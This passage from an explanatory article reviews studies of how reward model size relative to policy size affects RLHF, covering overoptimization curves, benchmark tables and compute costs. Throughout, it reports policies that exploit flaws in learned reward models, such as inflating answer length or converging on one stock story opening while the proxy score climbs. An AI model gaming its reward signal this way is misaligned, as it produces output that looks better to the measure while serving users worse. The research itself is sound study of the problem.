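The fitted values changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size, so each tenfold increase in size brought a similar improvement. The reward models ranged from 1/400 of the policy's size to 2.5 times its size. If matching the policy's size mattered in itself, the trend should bend near the policy's 1.2 billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues report no such bend.

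The main weakness of the experiment is that it treats a 6B gold model's scores as the ground truth, so a policy that exploited errors in those scores would appear to have improved. The researchers also warn that real human labels contain errors that their setup leaves out, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Reward models larger than the policy

Later experiments mostly start with a reward model the same size as the policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, compared 9B and 32B reward models, trained on the same data, for a 9B policy. The table gives the policy's average score on five tests of mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. The SFT model scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

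| Training method | Answers sampled per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The reward model the same size as the policy added 1.3 to 2.4 points. The larger one beat it in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, which is a small gain for more than three times the parameters. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the smaller 9B reward model clearly produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted the noise in human preferences more closely, but they did not test this.

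In their work on Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 7B reasoning model against reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, all built from Qwen2.5 chat models. The 72B reward model gave the best style-corrected results on Arena Hard. The policy trained against it also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition than the one trained against the 7B reward model, while code results stayed within 1%.

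The 7B reward model had as many parameters as its policy, but the policy still overoptimized against it. Much of the policy's gain on Arena Hard disappeared under the style correction, and its answers kept getting longer during training. Answer length was far more stable with the 72B reward model. The smaller reward models also gave noisier scores, so the team needed extra measures, such as a penalty on drift and rescaled rewards, to keep training from collapsing.

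A larger reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, though. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares 13B and 70B reward models built from Tulu 2 and trained on either UltraFeedback or a mixture of datasets. Larger size and more varied data both made the reward models better at choosing among 16 sampled answers. In PPO, however, only the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback produced a better policy overall than the 13B model trained on the same data. The models trained on the mixture were also much better than that 13B model at choosing among sampled answers, but using them in PPO made no overall difference to the policy.

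*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the newest and most detailed test of the ratio. It varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy, using Qwen3 models on a story-writing task. The reward models are generative and pick the better of two stories. One type gives only its verdict and was trained with supervised fine-tuning, while the other reasons first and was trained with reinforcement learning. The policy trains with online DPO, in which it writes two stories for a prompt, the reward model picks one, and the policy learns from that pair.

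As in Gao's work, a larger model served as the ground truth. The researchers trained a 32B model on Reddit votes for human-written stories, used it to label the training data for reward models of 0.6B to 14B, and then used it to compare the policies' stories. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Each figure below averages a run's five best snapshots.

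| Policy | Reward model | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | not among the top runs |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

Increasing the size of a verdict-only reward model from 4B to 14B raised the 4B policy's rating by 163 points, which corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. So increasing a reward model's size can keep improving a policy even when the reward model is already well above the policy's size. Among reasoning reward models, the 8B version did slightly better than the 14B one.

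Each setting had one training run, and the intervals the researchers give for similar differences are around 100 points wide, so the 46-point rating increase from 4B to 8B may be noise. The 32B judge is also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so a larger verdict-only reward model may simply match its preferences better. The judge also rated some dull writing highly. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only reward model, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line.

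### Larger policies against the same reward model

In the reverse experiment, Gao and colleagues held the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters and trained a 1.2B and a 6B policy against it, which are 100 and 500 times larger. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift as the smaller policy's, although they had expected it to exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both policies.

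Gao and colleagues repeated the test with a 3B reward model and got similar results. They tried only two policy sizes, but one was smaller than the reward model and the other larger, so this is a direct, if small, check on the rule. The reward model wasn't noticeably easier for the larger policy to exploit. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly reweights the answers a policy already tends to give, in which case a larger policy starts from better answers without optimizing harder against the reward model.

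Raychev and colleagues found that the larger policies peaked sooner when trained with a 4B reasoning reward model. Their 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, and then both got worse. In Gao's runs, the larger policy drifted more slowly per step, so it presumably peaked later. The two studies therefore disagree about whether a larger policy overoptimizes sooner. They differ in the reward model, the training method and the task, and either result could be specific to its setup. With verdict-only reward models, larger policies reached higher ratings at every size Raychev and colleagues tested.

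Hou and colleagues tested much larger policies. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9B to 200B, so the reward model still improved a policy six times its size. The gain also shrank with a 200B reward model, which was at least as large as every policy. The decline is therefore more likely due to stronger policies having less room to improve than to the reward model being too small.

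### More accurate reward models that train worse policies

Larger reward models are usually more accurate, but a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. The researchers graded the policies with separate high-accuracy models for each task. They found that the moderately accurate reward models kept the policy's drift steadier during training, which they think helped the policy generalize. They compared reward models by accuracy rather than size, so the result is only indirect evidence about size.

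Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal. Reasoning reward models were more accurate than verdict-only ones at every size, but the verdict-only ones produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Within a single training run, a 4B reasoning reward model was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. A second, larger judge did not confirm the advantage of verdict-only models. It chose their policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

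One cause may be that the reward models were trained and tested on human-written stories, but during policy training they judged the policy's own stories, which change as the policy learns. Two reward models with the same error rate can also make mistakes on different pairs and so push the policy in different directions.

The spread of the scores is another possible cause, since a policy learns slowly from nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues proved that, for this reason, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve a policy than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so it doesn't show that this usually happens.

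The gains from size still hold, because Gao's, NVIDIA's and Hou's groups measured the policies as well as the reward models. But a developer can't infer those gains from a reward model benchmark. NVIDIA's 7B reward model scored 92.0 on RewardBench and its 72B one scored 95.2, a small difference that was a poor guide to how much longer the policy's answers would be with the 7B model.

### What a larger reward model costs

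Scoring an answer can take far fewer memory reads than generating it, even when the reward model is ten times larger than the policy. Suppose a 7B policy writes a 500-token answer. It needs one pass through the network per token, and each pass reads all 7 billion weights from memory, for 3.5 trillion reads in total. A 70B reward model with a scalar head processes the finished answer in one pass, which takes 70 billion reads, 50 times fewer.

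The policy stores its intermediate results and processes only one new token per pass, so it does about 7 billion multiplications per token. The reward model does about 70 billion per token, but it processes all the tokens in parallel. Graphics processors multiply much faster than they fetch weights, so scoring a response can still take less time than writing it, though it does add some time.

Training updates add more compute. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, and an update takes about three times as much. For a 7B policy, the table totals the compute for generating the answer, scoring it, running the frozen reference copy and updating the policy, plus the value function's estimates and updates under PPO. The total assumes one update per answer and leaves out the prompt.

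| Method | Reward model | Value function | Billions of multiplications per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7B | none | 42 |
| GRPO | 70B | none | 105 |
| PPO | 7B | 7B | 70 |
| PPO | 70B | 7B | 133 |
| PPO | 70B | 70B | 385 |

Under GRPO, a reward model ten times larger makes training take about 2.5 times as much compute. Under PPO with a value function copied from the reward model, training takes 5.5 times as much, and most of the increase comes from the value function because it has to be trained. Starting the value function from a smaller model avoids this, but the value function then loses the benefit of starting from the reward model's weights. A larger reward model also needs more memory. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes for a 70B reward model, compared with 14 for a 7B one.

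A reward model that writes out its reasoning loses the computational advantage of a single pass. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, and Raychev and colleagues have the model judge every pair twice, once in each order. This extra compute is a practical reason to use reward models that output only a verdict, whatever their effect on quality.

### How much of the rule is measured

Developers have given three main reasons for using a large reward model. The best supported is that overoptimization sets in later with a larger one, which Gao and colleagues measured directly and NVIDIA's team saw in the length of its policy's answers. Some abilities also seem to need a minimum size, as when the 1.5B model in *WorldPM* failed to improve on any objective test. The knowledge argument has the least direct evidence, and it is the only one that concerns the policy's size, because the other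 two would favor a large reward model even for a tiny policy.

The reasons for using a small reward model are mostly practical. It takes less compute to run, and the savings are larger if PPO's value function is a copy of it. It is less clear whether a small reward model improves stability. OpenAI found its 175B reward models unstable to train, while NVIDIA's team found that small reward models made later reinforcement learning unstable. These findings can both be true, since the problems arise at different stages.

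A team with a small reward model can also retrain it on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a total drift $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Small reward models have the largest $\beta$, so they should gain the most from retraining. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, and the researchers expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

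Several policies have improved against reward models much smaller than themselves.

| Work | Policy | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 12M | Gold score rose, then fell |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175B | 6B | Labelers strongly preferred it to GPT-3 |
| Hou and colleagues | 200B | 32B | 1.9% gain on reasoning tests |
| Raychev and colleagues | 8B | 4B | Highest average rating in the study |

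These cases show that a smaller reward model can work, but not that it works as well as a larger one would have. Raychev and colleagues come closest to testing this by dividing 12 billion parameters between the policy and the reward model. With verdict-only reward models, an 8B policy with a 4B reward model was rated 1645, against 1513 for a 4B policy with an 8B reward model. With reasoning reward models, the 4B policy with the 8B reward model did better, 1488 to 1402. A developer with a fixed number of parameters may therefore do better to put more of them in the policy, though the result depended on the type of reward model, and a larger policy also costs users more to run.

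Making the reward model the same size as the policy looks mostly like a convention. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, gives each policy of 1B to 3B a reward model of the same size, and the only size choice it explains is that the model supplying the true scores must be stronger than the reward model. Using one size is convenient because a single SFT checkpoint can start both models, and it keeps the reward model from being an obvious weak point. But no experiment described here found a change in behavior where the two sizes are equal. Gao's trend continued smoothly through that point, and in work by Hou's group, NVIDIA and Raychev's group, reward models larger than the policy often still brought gains.

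The size experiments also leave the knowledge argument largely untested. None of them measured what the reward model and the policy each knew, and those that used a learned judge could detect only errors that the judge could recognize. A test would need questions with checkable answers, including some that the policy knows and the smaller reward model doesn't. It would train the policy against reward models of different sizes and compare how often the policy makes false claims on those questions afterward.
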